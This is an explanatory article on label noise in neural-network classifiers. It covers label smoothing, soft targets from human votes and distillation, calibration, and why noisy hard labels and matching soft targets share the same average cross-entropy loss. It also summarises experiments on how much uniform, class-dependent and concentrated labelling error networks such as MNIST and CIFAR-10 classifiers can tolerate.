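# Label noise and smoothed targets: how neural networks learn when training labels favour a wrong class

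## Hard labels, soft targets and kinds of label error

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or one of the ten numerals for a scanned digit. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples that people or other programs have labelled. Some of those labels are wrong. Researchers call these errors label noise and study how much they harm the trained network. Other researchers alter the labels on purpose, spreading each example's target over several classes instead of naming one. The two can give the same average training loss, for example when a fifth of the images of some kind carry a wrong label in one dataset, and all of them carry a target of 80% for the correct class and 20% for the wrong one in another. The resulting networks can still behave differently.

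### How a classifier learns

Handwritten digits make a convenient example, because a 1 with a long upstroke really does look like a 7. The standard collection, MNIST, has 60,000 training images, each 28 pixels square. A network turns the pixels of an image into one score per class (the scores also go by the name "logits"). The softmax function then converts the scores z into probabilities p that add up to one:

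pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the network computes scores for one image of 2.0 for class 1, 0.6 for class 7, and very low values for the other eight digits. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.80 for "1" and 0.20 for "7".

A loss function measures how bad that answer is during training. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where the target q is the set of probabilities the network should have produced. If the target puts all its probability on the recorded class, the other terms are zero, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to that class. In the example, the loss is 0.22 if the recorded label is 1 and 1.61 if it is 7.

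Gradient descent lowers the loss by calculating how it would change with each of the network's weights, then moving every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats this over small batches of examples many thousands of times. For cross-entropy with softmax, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class k is pₖ − qₖ, the network's probability for that class minus the target probability. Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "7". If the label is 1, the derivative for the score of "1" is −0.2, so the update pushes that score up slightly. If the label is 7, the derivative for the score of "7" is −0.8, so the push is stronger. A label therefore has a larger effect on its own score when the network gives it a low probability.

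Training accuracy is the share of training examples on which the network's answer matches the recorded label. Test accuracy is the same share on examples held back from training. With label noise, test accuracy can be higher than training accuracy, which is unusual. Suppose 20% of the 1s in a training set are labelled 7 and all other labels are correct. A network that answers "1" for every 1 has a training accuracy of only 80% on those images, because it disagrees with the wrong labels, but it scores 100% on them in a test set with correct labels. A network with perfect training accuracy has also fitted each wrong label, which is called memorisation. Most experiments on label noise corrupt the training labels and leave the test labels clean, so that test accuracy measures whether the network learned the correct classes.

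### Hard labels and soft targets

A hard label is a target that puts all probability on one class, while a soft target spreads it over several classes. Soft targets come from three main sources, and what the probabilities mean depends on the source.

Label smoothing is the most mechanical of them. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it as a way to keep a network from becoming too sure of itself. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the score of the recorded class pulls further away from the rest, and no finite gap is ever enough. Smoothing replaces the hard label q with

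q′ₖ = (1 − ε)·qₖ + ε/K

where K is the number of classes and ε a small fixed weight. With ten digits and ε = 0.1, an image of a 1 gets a target of 0.91 for "1" and 0.01 for each other digit. The "7" gets no more than the "8", although people confuse 1s with 7s far more often, and a sloppy 1 gets exactly the same target as a neat one. The original experiments used ε = 0.1 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and cut the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

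A soft target built from people's votes reflects the particular image. If a hundred people look at a 1 with a long upstroke, and twenty read it as a 7 and the rest as a 1, the target can be 0.8 for 1 and 0.2 for 7. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 such judgements, about 51 per image, for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck. Researchers had usually kept only the majority's choice. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues point out that this is the best estimate only if every other class has a probability of zero for that image.

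The remaining source is another network. In distillation, a large "teacher" network (or a group of them) classifies the training images, and a smaller "student" learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The idea goes back to work by Rich Caruana and collaborators in 2006. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it its present form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They observed that a teacher's small probabilities are informative. For example, one handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse. Numbers that small hardly affect the loss, so they divide all the scores by a "temperature" before the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the 0.80 and 0.20 of the example above become roughly 0.67 and 0.33. In their MNIST experiment, a small network made 146 test errors when trained on hard labels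 and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's softened outputs. The teacher made 67.

A student network can learn its teacher's mistakes. Peterson and colleagues note that there is no guarantee that the similarities a network has learned between classes are correct.

### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Researchers commonly measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. This measure covers only the class the network ranks highest. A stricter definition applies to the whole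 list of probabilities, so that when the network gives "7" a probability of 0.2, "7" is the correct class one time in five.

Guo and colleagues found that the accurate networks of their day were badly overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of networks are both accurate and well calibrated.

A soft target is also called calibrated when its probabilities match the true frequencies of the classes for inputs of that kind. Label smoothing achieves this only by accident, while a large number of careful votes may come close. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained networks on the CIFAR-10 votes and found an expected calibration error of about 0.02 with the votes as soft targets, 0.06 with label smoothing and 0.07 with majority labels. Accuracy varied little, from 85.7% to 86.9%.

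The phrase "true frequencies" is ambiguous, though, because the twenty people who read a 1 as a 7 may reveal something about the image or may have made a mistake. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) argues that where annotators legitimately disagree, for instance over whether a request is polite, the distribution of votes is itself the correct target. Work on label noise usually assumes instead that each input has one correct class and the other labels are errors. Each assumption fits some data, but we can't tell which one applies from the votes alone, because an ambiguous digit and a clear digit with careless readers can produce the same 80 to 20 split. A target of 0.8 and 0.2 is calibrated for the ambiguous digit, but for the clear digit it matches the recorded labels, errors included, rather than the correct class.

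### Where the wrong labels fall

A noise rate such as 20% doesn't specify which examples are mislabelled or which classes they are mislabelled as. Researchers use a few standard models of label noise to describe these patterns.

Under uniform noise, a random share of the labels is replaced with labels drawn with equal probability from all classes. With ten classes, a tenth of the new labels are correct, so replacing 20% of the labels makes only 18% of all labels wrong. Some papers, such as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026), instead define the noise rate δ so that a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each of the K − 1 wrong classes with probability δ/(K − 1). The difference between the two conventions is small with many classes and large with two.

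Class-dependent noise allows some confusions to be more common than others. A transition matrix describes this noise. It has one row for each correct class and one column for each recorded class, and its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of class i receives the label j. In the digit example, the row for 1 has 0.8 in the column for 1 and 0.2 in the column for 7, and all the other rows have a 1 on the diagonal. The matrix need not be symmetric, and this one isn't, because no 7 is recorded as a 1. If the set contains equally many 1s and 7s, a sixth of the images recorded as 7 are really 1s, while every image recorded as 1 is correct. The noisy label distribution for a given image is the sum of the matrix's rows, each weighted by the probability that the image belongs to that row's class.

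A single table gives every 1 the same chance of each wrong label, but real annotators make more mistakes on a blurry X-ray than on a sharp one. With input-dependent noise, the chance of each wrong label depends on the image as well as on its class. Islam and colleagues produce such noise by damaging images step by step and letting a pool of classifiers label the results. Thickened strokes close the open top of a 4 until it looks like a 9, and specks of noise fill the gaps in a 5 until it looks like an 8.

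Concentrated noise is the extreme case of input-dependent noise, in which the errors gather on one kind of input. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, give the example of an annotator who sorts pictures into cats and dogs and marks every poodle as a cat. Similarly, suppose a fifth of all 1s have a long upstroke and the annotator labels each of those as a 7. The noise rate is still 20%, and the transition matrix is the same as above. But no 1 with a long upstroke has the correct label in the training data, whereas four out of five would if the errors had fallen at random.

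### What "mostly wrong" can mean

People describe training data as "mostly wrong" in at least three different situations, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

A label error can affect a single example. If an image of a 1 has 7 as its only label, that label is entirely wrong, though similar images may all be labelled correctly.

A second condition is that, among the images of some kind, wrong labels together outnumber correct ones. The third is that a single wrong class appears as a label more often than the correct class does. These two conditions are the same with two classes but differ with ten, because the wrong labels can be spread across nine classes. The table shows four ways of labelling 100 images of the digit 1.

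| Labelling of 100 images of a 1 | Recorded as 1 | Recorded as 7 | Recorded as each other digit | Wrong in total | Most common label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth labelled 7 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Ten kept correct, 90 labelled at random | 19 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| Most labelled 7 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 7 |
| Errors spread, but leaning towards 7 | 20 | 24 | 7 | 80 | 7 |

The random labelling has more errors than either of the rows below it, but "1" is still twice as common as any other label. With ten classes and the noise rate as Islam and colleagues define it, the correct class remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) came close to this limit in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by adding 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one, a noise ratio (α) of 100. About 11 of every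 101 labels are then correct, while each of the nine wrong classes gets about 10.

Whether the correct label is the most common one also depends on which group is counted. If poodles make up 5% of the dogs, the annotator who calls them cats still labels 95% of the dogs correctly, and "dog" is by far the most common label for dogs, even though every poodle is labelled "cat".

### Choosing the top class or sampling

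A trained classifier outputs probabilities, and a separate rule turns them into an answer. Top-1 prediction, the rule image classifiers usually use, picks the class with the highest probability. "Top-1 accuracy" is the share of test images for which that class is correct. Sampling instead draws an answer at random according to the probabilities, so a class with probability 0.2 comes up one time in five on average. Language models, which produce text word by word, usually sample.

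The choice between top-1 prediction and sampling determines how much the same label noise lowers accuracy. Drory and colleagues observed that the output of a network trained on noisy labels tends to resemble the mix of labels on similar training images, at least if training stops before the network fits individual errors. Suppose a network reproduces that mix exactly for the labellings in the table. With a fifth of the 1s labelled 7, it gives "1" a probability of 0.8, so top-1 prediction is right on every 1 and sampling is right on 80% of them. With 90 of the 100 labels random, top-1 prediction is still always right, but sampling is right only 19% of the time. When 60 of the 100 labels are 7, top-1 prediction is wrong on every 1, while sampling is still right on 40% of them.

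## Why wrong labels and smoothed targets have the same average loss

The examples above assumed a network that reproduces the mix of labels exactly. Cross-entropy training favours such a network because no other output has a lower average loss. The proof is short and also shows that, for any network, randomly wrong labels and the matching soft target have the same average loss.

### From sampled labels to a soft target

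Take a single image, and let qₖ be the probability that its recorded label is class k, errors included. The network gives class k the probability pₖ. If the recorded label turns out to be y, the loss is −log p_y. To average over the labels, weight each possible loss by its probability:

E[−log p_y] = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy for a soft target q. The equality is exact because cross-entropy is linear in the target. A hard label is a list of zeros with a single 1, and the average of many such lists is q. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* uses the same identity in the other direction, describing the loss for a soft target as the expected loss for a label drawn from that target.

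To find the output with the lowest average loss, split the sum in two:

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ + Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ/pₖ)

The first term is the entropy of q, which measures how unpredictable the label is and doesn't depend on the network. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since log t ≤ t − 1, the sum Σₖ qₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) is at most Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ), which is zero, so the divergence can't be negative. It equals zero only when p = q. The best output is therefore the noisy label distribution q, and the remaining loss is its entropy.

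Suppose each image of a 1 has a 20% chance of being labelled 7. The table shows the loss for four outputs that split their probability between "1" and "7".

| Probability given to "1" | Loss if the label is 1 | Loss if the label is 7 | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |

The average loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.8 for "1" and 0.2 for "7". A network that gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 has a higher average loss than one that gives each digit 0.5.

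In *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026) prove the same result for a whole population of inputs. If the network can output the right probabilities for every input, sampled labels and exact soft targets have the same minimiser, and the lowest loss is the label's entropy given the input, averaged over all inputs.

### Uniform noise is label smoothing

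If uniform noise replaces a share ε of the labels with random draws from all K classes, the correct class has probability 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class has probability ε/K. These are the probabilities in the label-smoothing target. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture* explains its smoothed target as the result of such random replacement, and *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) states the equivalence explicitly.

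The equivalence also holds for images whose class is uncertain. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) show in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* that if the true class probabilities are p\*, smoothing trains the network to predict (1 − ε)·p\* + ε/K. This shrinks the gaps between the class probabilities but keeps their order for any ε below 1, so the top-1 prediction does not change.

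Other patterns of noise correspond to other soft targets. When a fifth of the 1s are labelled 7, the matching target gives 0.8 to "1" and 0.2 to "7". Label smoothing with ε = 0.2 would instead give 0.82 to "1" and 0.02 to each of the nine other digits.

The diluted datasets of Rolnick and colleagues are an extreme case of uniform noise. At a noise ratio of α, the share of random labels is ε = α/(1 + α). For a ratio of 100 and ten classes, the correct class gets a probability of 11/101 ≈ 0.109 and each wrong class 10/101 ≈ 0.099. A network that outputs these probabilities still ranks the correct class first on every image, but its average loss is 2.3022, only about 0.0004 lower than the 2.3026 of a network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1.

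### The gradients agree only on average

With a soft target, as explained above, the derivative of the loss for the score of class k is pₖ − qₖ. With a sampled label it is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. Since yₖ equals 1 with probability qₖ, the average of pₖ − yₖ is pₖ − qₖ, the same as for the soft target. The sampled version also varies from one label to the next, with variance

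Var(pₖ − yₖ) = qₖ(1 − qₖ)

A fixed soft target adds no such variance. Suppose the network already gives "1" a probability of 0.8, which minimises the average loss. With the soft target, the loss's derivative with respect to that score is zero and the network doesn't change. With sampled labels, the derivative is −0.2 four times out of five and +0.8 the fifth time. Each label therefore still moves the weights, although the derivatives average to zero, with a variance of 0.16. If a batch contains B such images with independent labels, the variance of the average derivative is 0.16/B.

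Morad and colleagues analyse how this affects training, under assumptions that include a loss with no bad local minima. With exact soft targets, the gradient for every image is zero at the optimum, so it no longer matters which images are in a batch, and the network converges to the optimum. With sampled labels, it converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size grows with the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the variance of the gradient. In their synthetic experiment, the networks approached the lowest loss at the same speed, but those trained on hard labels kept fluctuating around it.

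The advantage of soft targets depends on accurate probabilities. When Morad and colleagues added random errors to the soft targets, the fluctuations returned, and their formula implies that large enough errors make soft targets worse than hard labels. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) explains the advantage with a statistical argument it credits to Menon and colleagues (2021). Part of the variance of the training loss comes from the choice of images and part from the choice of labels for those images. Using true class probabilities as targets removes the second part.

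### Replacing the noisy labels by their average

Rolnick and colleagues compared the two kinds of target directly. They trained a small convolutional network, which scans an image with learned filters, on MNIST with increasing numbers of random labels, using batches of 32 to 256 examples. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, but less so with larger batches.

They then asked what would happen with an infinitely large batch. To simulate one, they removed the noisy labels and trained on the correct labels with a "noisy loss function":

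H_α = −[1/(1 + α)]·log p_c − [α/(m(1 + α))]·Σₖ log pₖ

Here c is the correct class and m is the number of classes. This loss is cross-entropy with label smoothing at ε = α/(1 + α), so it has the same average as the loss on the noisy labels but doesn't sample labels. With this loss, accuracy did not fall as α increased, so label sampling must have caused the drop in accuracy in the first experiment.

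According to Rolnick and colleagues, the gradients from random labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from the slightly more frequent correct labels add up. A noisy batch then carries as much information as a smaller clean one, so they say that noise reduces the "effective batch size".

In the digit example, a network early in training gives each digit a probability of about 0.1. A correct label on an image of a 1 then pushes up the score of "1" with a strength of 0.9. At a noise ratio of 100, the average push is 101 times weaker, at 0.0089. The push from a single label has a standard deviation of 0.31, so the random part of the average shrinks to the size of the useful part only after about 1,200 labelled images of a 1. A batch of 256 digits has about 26 such images, so most of each step is noise. The network learns because the small useful part points the same way from step to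 step.

By the same calculation, the total number of labels needed for a given signal-to-noise ratio grows as (1 + α)². Only one label in every 1 + α is guaranteed to be correct, so the number of clean examples needed should grow roughly in proportion to α. Rolnick and colleagues measured slightly faster growth.

A lower learning rate also helps, because the network then sees more labels before its weights have moved far. In most of their experiments, Rolnick and colleagues kept the batch size at 128, tried four learning rates between 0.01 and 0.5, and kept the best. The best rate was generally lower when there was more noise. For a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best rate on clean data was 1, but training at that rate became unstable once they added noise.

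Theoretical work on simpler models supports this account. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) finds that the test loss caused by label noise in a linear model is proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the noise, divided by the batch size. Doubling the batch size therefore reduces this loss as much as halving the learning rate. *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024), however, describes a threshold, the gradient noise scale, beyond which a larger batch brings little benefit.

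### What effective batch size leaves out

Rolnick and colleagues write that, with large batches, more noise makes the true gradient smaller without changing its direction. That is only accurate early in training. The gradient of the noisy loss function on the scores has two parts:

p − q = [1/(1 + α)]·(p − y) + [α/(1 + α)]·(p − u)

where y is the correct hard label and u the uniform distribution. While the network's output is still close to uniform, the second part is close to zero, and what remains is the clean gradient divided by 1 + α. Their optimiser, AdaDelta, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a uniformly smaller gradient probably costs little. As the network grows more confident, the second part pulls it back towards uniform, and the two parts balance at p = q. Top-1 accuracy doesn't register this pull. A network that sampled its answers would be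 right only 11% of the time at a noise ratio of 100, even with the noisy loss function.

The variance can be useful, which the idea of effective batch size also leaves out. In *DisturbLabel*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2016) made a similar comparison and got the opposite result. At every training step, they replaced a random share of the correct labels, drawing new replacements each time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this gave clearly better accuracy than ordinary training, while the averaged soft target gave nearly the same accuracy. On the full MNIST dataset, the redrawn labels cut the error rate from 0.86% to 0.66%.

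Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) offer an explanation in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. They show that when each label flips at random, with a new draw at every step, training behaves as if it used the smoothed loss plus a penalty on "sharp" solutions, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot. The penalty's strength is the learning rate times the label variance, divided by the batch size. For two classes with the logistic loss and a flip probability of r, that variance is r(1 − r), the same expression as above. In one experiment, they started from a network that fitted every CIFAR-10 training label but scored only 48% on the test set. Training with a flip probability of 0.2 brought its test accuracy to within one percentage point of a normally trained network's.

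The three quantities that determine the test loss in the linear model therefore also determine the strength of a helpful penalty here. The two comparisons probably disagree mostly because they used different amounts of noise. Xie and colleagues saw gains when they redrew about 10% or 20% of the labels, but at 50% their network learned more slowly and less accurately than at those lower rates. Rolnick and colleagues often used many times more random labels than reliable ones.

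Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, caution that flipping labels and smoothing targets are equivalent in expectation but need not produce similar training. They analyse a two-layer network whose inputs contain a weak class signal and a lot of irrelevant variation. Trained with ordinary gradient descent, the network fits the irrelevant variation and gets at least 24% of test examples wrong. When a small share of labels is flipped at random at each step, the training loss stays high but the test error becomes very small. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, find that label noise drives their model out of a "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely change from their starting values, and into one in which it learns new features.

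### Where the equality breaks down

The equality depends on the loss function. With the absolute error Σₖ |pₖ − yₖ|, the average loss over sampled labels is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the most common label, but the loss against a fixed soft target q is lowest at p = q. The digit network would then give "1" a probability of 1 if trained on sampled labels and 0.8 if trained on the soft target.

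The soft target must also match the noise on each image. If an annotator labels every long-upstroke 1 as a 7, the matching targets are "7" for those images and "1" for the rest. A target of 0.8 and 0.2 on every 1 has the same transition matrix but a different average loss. A network too simple to output q for every image can only approximate q, but its average loss is still the same with noisy labels as with matching soft targets.

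The equality fails in practice because datasets are finite. The derivation holds the network's output fixed while the label varies. In a real dataset, each image usually has one recorded label, and the network trains on that label repeatedly, so its output depends on the label by the second pass.

If 20 of 100 identical scans of the digit 1 are labelled 7, no network can get an average loss below 0.50. If the scans differ in a few pixels, a large network can learn which 20 have the wrong label, answer "7" for only those, and bring the training loss close to zero. If every scan instead has a soft target of 0.8 for 1 and 0.2 for 7, the lowest possible loss is 0.50 whether or not the scans differ.

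Larger batches can't restore the equality. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, point out that when a batch contains the whole training set, every step applies the gradient of the same wrong labels, so their effect builds up. With small batches, the mislabelled examples change from step to step, and an update that helps the network fit one set of wrong labels generally doesn't help it fit the next. The noisy loss function of Rolnick and colleagues avoids this problem by averaging over all the labels an image might have received, but they needed the correct label of every image to calculate it.

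## How much wrong labelling a network withstands

The noisy loss function requires correct labels, which someone with a mislabelled dataset usually doesn't have, so the network has to learn from right and wrong labels together. How well it learns depends less on the number of wrong labels than on whether any single wrong class becomes as common as the correct one. That point, called the crossover, comes at 50% wrong labels with two classes and at 90% with ten classes if the errors are spread evenly.

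### Diluting correct labels with random ones

Rolnick and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2017. Previous experiments had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, so more noise also meant fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct example and added α randomly labelled ones for each. They then trained ordinary networks without correcting for noise and measured accuracy on clean test labels. The table shows the highest noise ratio they tried on each dataset and the resulting label shares.

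| Dataset | Network | Noise ratio | Share of the correct label | Share of each wrong label | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 101-layer residual | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | over 85% |
| ImageNet | 18-layer residual | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | over 70% (top-5) |

(A residual network has shortcut connections that skip layers. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five that the network ranks highest.)

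The noise ratios in the table aren't comparable across datasets. On ImageNet, the random labels are spread over 1,000 classes, so the correct label is still about 200 times as common as any other. On MNIST at a ratio of 100, the correct label is only 10% more common than any other.

Larger networks tolerated wrong labels better. At a ratio of 100 on MNIST, a perceptron, which has a single layer of weights, reached 40% accuracy. Networks with more layers lost accuracy more slowly, and the convolutional network did best. On CIFAR-10, the residual network also lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks with four or six layers.

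Larger networks are also better at memorising wrong labels, but this experiment made memorisation difficult. Rolnick and colleagues mostly reused the same images, so each image appeared once with its correct label and α times with random ones. A network gives the same output every time it is given the same image, so when α is 100 it can't fit all 101 conflicting labels.

To reach 91%, the network must have combined the labels of many images, because learning the most common label of each image separately would not be enough. At a ratio of 100, an image has on average about 11 correct labels and 10 labels for each wrong digit, so on most images some wrong digit outnumbers the correct one by chance.

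Rolnick and colleagues tested whether reusing images had made the task easier. They took 2,500 correctly labelled digits and drew the noisy examples either from the same images or from the rest of MNIST. Accuracy was essentially the same in both cases. But the rest of the training set has only 57,500 images, or 23 for each correct label, so this comparison can't reach 100 noisy examples per correct one without reusing images.

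They also tried noisy examples from outside the dataset. When they added images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and gave them random CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Images of pure static with random labels did not noticeably reduce accuracy at any noise ratio. A plausible reason is that a dog labelled "truck" contradicts what the network learns from other dogs, while static resembles nothing in the test set. Images collected from the web often belong to none of the intended classes, so a given share of bad examples may reduce accuracy less in web data than in the main experiments.

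### Errors that favour one class

Real errors rarely spread evenly over all the wrong classes. Rolnick and colleagues therefore ran a second test on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. With uniform noise at this ratio, the correct digit gets 14.3% of the labels and each wrong digit gets 9.5%. They then made the wrong digits' shares unequal, raising the largest in steps until it matched the correct digit's share.

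Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise over almost the whole range. It dropped sharply only once the most frequent wrong label was about as common as the correct one. The choice of that wrong digit made little difference, although a random choice lowered accuracy slightly more than choosing the digit the network most easily confused with the correct one.

Rolnick and colleagues stopped their experiment when a wrong label became as common as the correct one. The results support their claim that networks tolerate uneven noise if the correct label stays slightly more common than any wrong one, but they don't cover data in which a wrong label is the most common.

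### Predictions follow the labels of similar images

Drory and colleagues offer an explanation based on a much simpler method, the nearest-neighbour classifier. It stores the training images and gives a new image the most common label among the most similar stored ones. Convolutional networks behave in much the same way, since their outputs tend to resemble the mix of labels on similar training images. When 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the output for the correct class was typically near 0.73 and the output for each other class near 0.03, which are also the shares of the correct label and of each wrong label in the training data.

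The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier is easier to calculate than that of a network. In general, it is the probability that the correct label comes up more often than any other among the neighbours. Suppose each class has one alternative, each label flips to it independently with probability δ, and the classifier uses an odd number N of neighbours. If all neighbours truly belong to the same class as the new image, the formula of Drory and colleagues reduces to

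Q = Σₙ C(N, n)·(1 − δ)ⁿ·δᴺ⁻ⁿ, with n running from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here n is the number of neighbours with a correct label, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose them. The sum covers every case in which correct labels are the majority.

When 30% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped, a single neighbour gives the right answer 70% of the time. The formula gives about 92% for 11 neighbours and more than 99.9% for 101.

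Extra neighbours help only if the labelling errors are independent. If the 30% of wrong labels all fall on one kind of image, nearly all the neighbours of such an image are mislabelled, while nearly all the neighbours of any other image are labelled correctly. Accuracy is then about 70% with either 11 or 101 neighbours.

Drory and colleagues tested this prediction on MNIST. To concentrate the noise, they sorted the images of each class into clusters, using features from a network trained on clean labels, and gave all the images in one cluster the same wrong label. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy was close to 100% when the errors were spread out and about 80% when they were concentrated. As the share of concentrated errors rose from roughly 10% to 50%, each extra percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about a point. In the digit example, if every long-upstroke 1 in the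 training set is labelled "7", the network learns to classify such images as 7s.

The networks' accuracy dropped noticeably only when a wrong label became nearly as common as the correct one. This happened near 90% noise when the wrong labels were spread uniformly over the classes, but near 50% when each class was mislabelled as only one other class. Above 50% in the second case, the wrong label is more common than the correct one, and the network learns the wrong label.

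The comparison with nearest neighbours is approximate and depends on when training stops. Drory and colleagues stopped early, before their networks could fit individual errors. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, studied networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. They found that such a network predicts class j for an image of class i with probability Tᵢⱼ, the corresponding entry in the transition matrix. If 20% of the labels are wrong, even with the errors evenly spread, the network is right on only about 80% of clean test images, the same accuracy as a classifier that uses a single nearest neighbour.

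### Why accuracy falls before the crossover

At a noise ratio of 100, "1" is still the most common label for a 1, with an average share of 10.9% against 9.9% for each wrong digit. Training on these averages through the noisy loss function did not reduce accuracy. Training on the actual labels lowered it by several points, because a wrong digit can outnumber the correct one by chance in a limited sample of labels.

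A short calculation shows how often this happens. Suppose the network bases its answer on a group of similar images of a 1, with m guaranteed correct labels and αm random ones. The random labels add equally to all ten digits on average, so the expected lead of "1" over any wrong digit is m. The actual lead varies because the random labels rarely divide evenly. Each digit receives about αm/10 of them, and the difference between two such counts has a variance of about 2αm/10, so the standard deviation of the lead is about √(αm/5). The table gives the results for m = 100.

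| Noise ratio | Random labels in the group | Expected lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Chance that some wrong digit comes out ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 14 | practically zero |
| 50 | 5,000 | 100 | 32 | about 0.6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 45 | about 8% |
| 200 | 20,000 | 100 | 63 | about 26% |

As the noise ratio α rises, the expected lead stays the same but the random variation grows. More data offsets this, because the lead grows in proportion to m, the number of correct labels in the group, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √m. The ratio of the lead to the standard deviation is √(5m/α), which stays constant if m grows in proportion to α. For example, to keep the expected lead at three standard deviations, the group needs 18 correct labels at a noise ratio of 10 and 90 at a ratio of 50.

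Rolnick and colleagues measured how many clean labels a convolutional network needs to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. It needed about 2,000 with 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 with 50, the same fivefold increase as in the calculation. The total number of labels, clean and random, grew much faster, from about 22,000 to about 510,000.

The calculation explains the growth but not the absolute numbers. A set of 2,000 clean labels has about 200 per digit, far more than 18, presumably because people write each digit in many ways and a network can't treat all 200 images as one group. Beyond the critical number, extra data hardly improved accuracy. An 18-layer residual network on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

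With two classes, labels lose their value quickly as the noise approaches the crossover. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) derives that, if the training loss corrects for a known flip rate δ, D noisy labels are worth D(1 − 2δ)² clean ones. Each label is worth 36% of a clean one at a flip rate of 20%, 4% at 40% and 0.04% at 49%. In practice, a network with a fixed amount of data therefore starts to fail some way before the crossover.

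### The limit in theory

With unlimited data, only the crossover limits how much wrong labelling a network can withstand, at least for uniform noise. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. Their proof starts with the argument given above for label smoothing. Uniform noise shrinks the gaps between an image's class probabilities but keeps their order, so the top class stays the same. For K classes, this holds as long as the probability δ of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K. The limit is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand.

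The rest of the proof relies on earlier results showing that the outputs of certain networks, including some with more weights than training examples, converge to the label probabilities as the training set grows. When these networks are trained on noisy labels, their outputs converge to the noisy label distribution, and their top-1 predictions become as accurate as those of the best possible classifier. An earlier guarantee, for networks whose training is stopped early, covered noise only up to 1/(4(K − 1)) for K classes, which is less than 3% for ten classes.

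Priebe and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, and accuracy declined very slowly until the noise reached the theoretical limit. When they instead changed labels only to the next class in the list, the limit was 50%, because all the mislabelled examples of a class then had the same wrong label.

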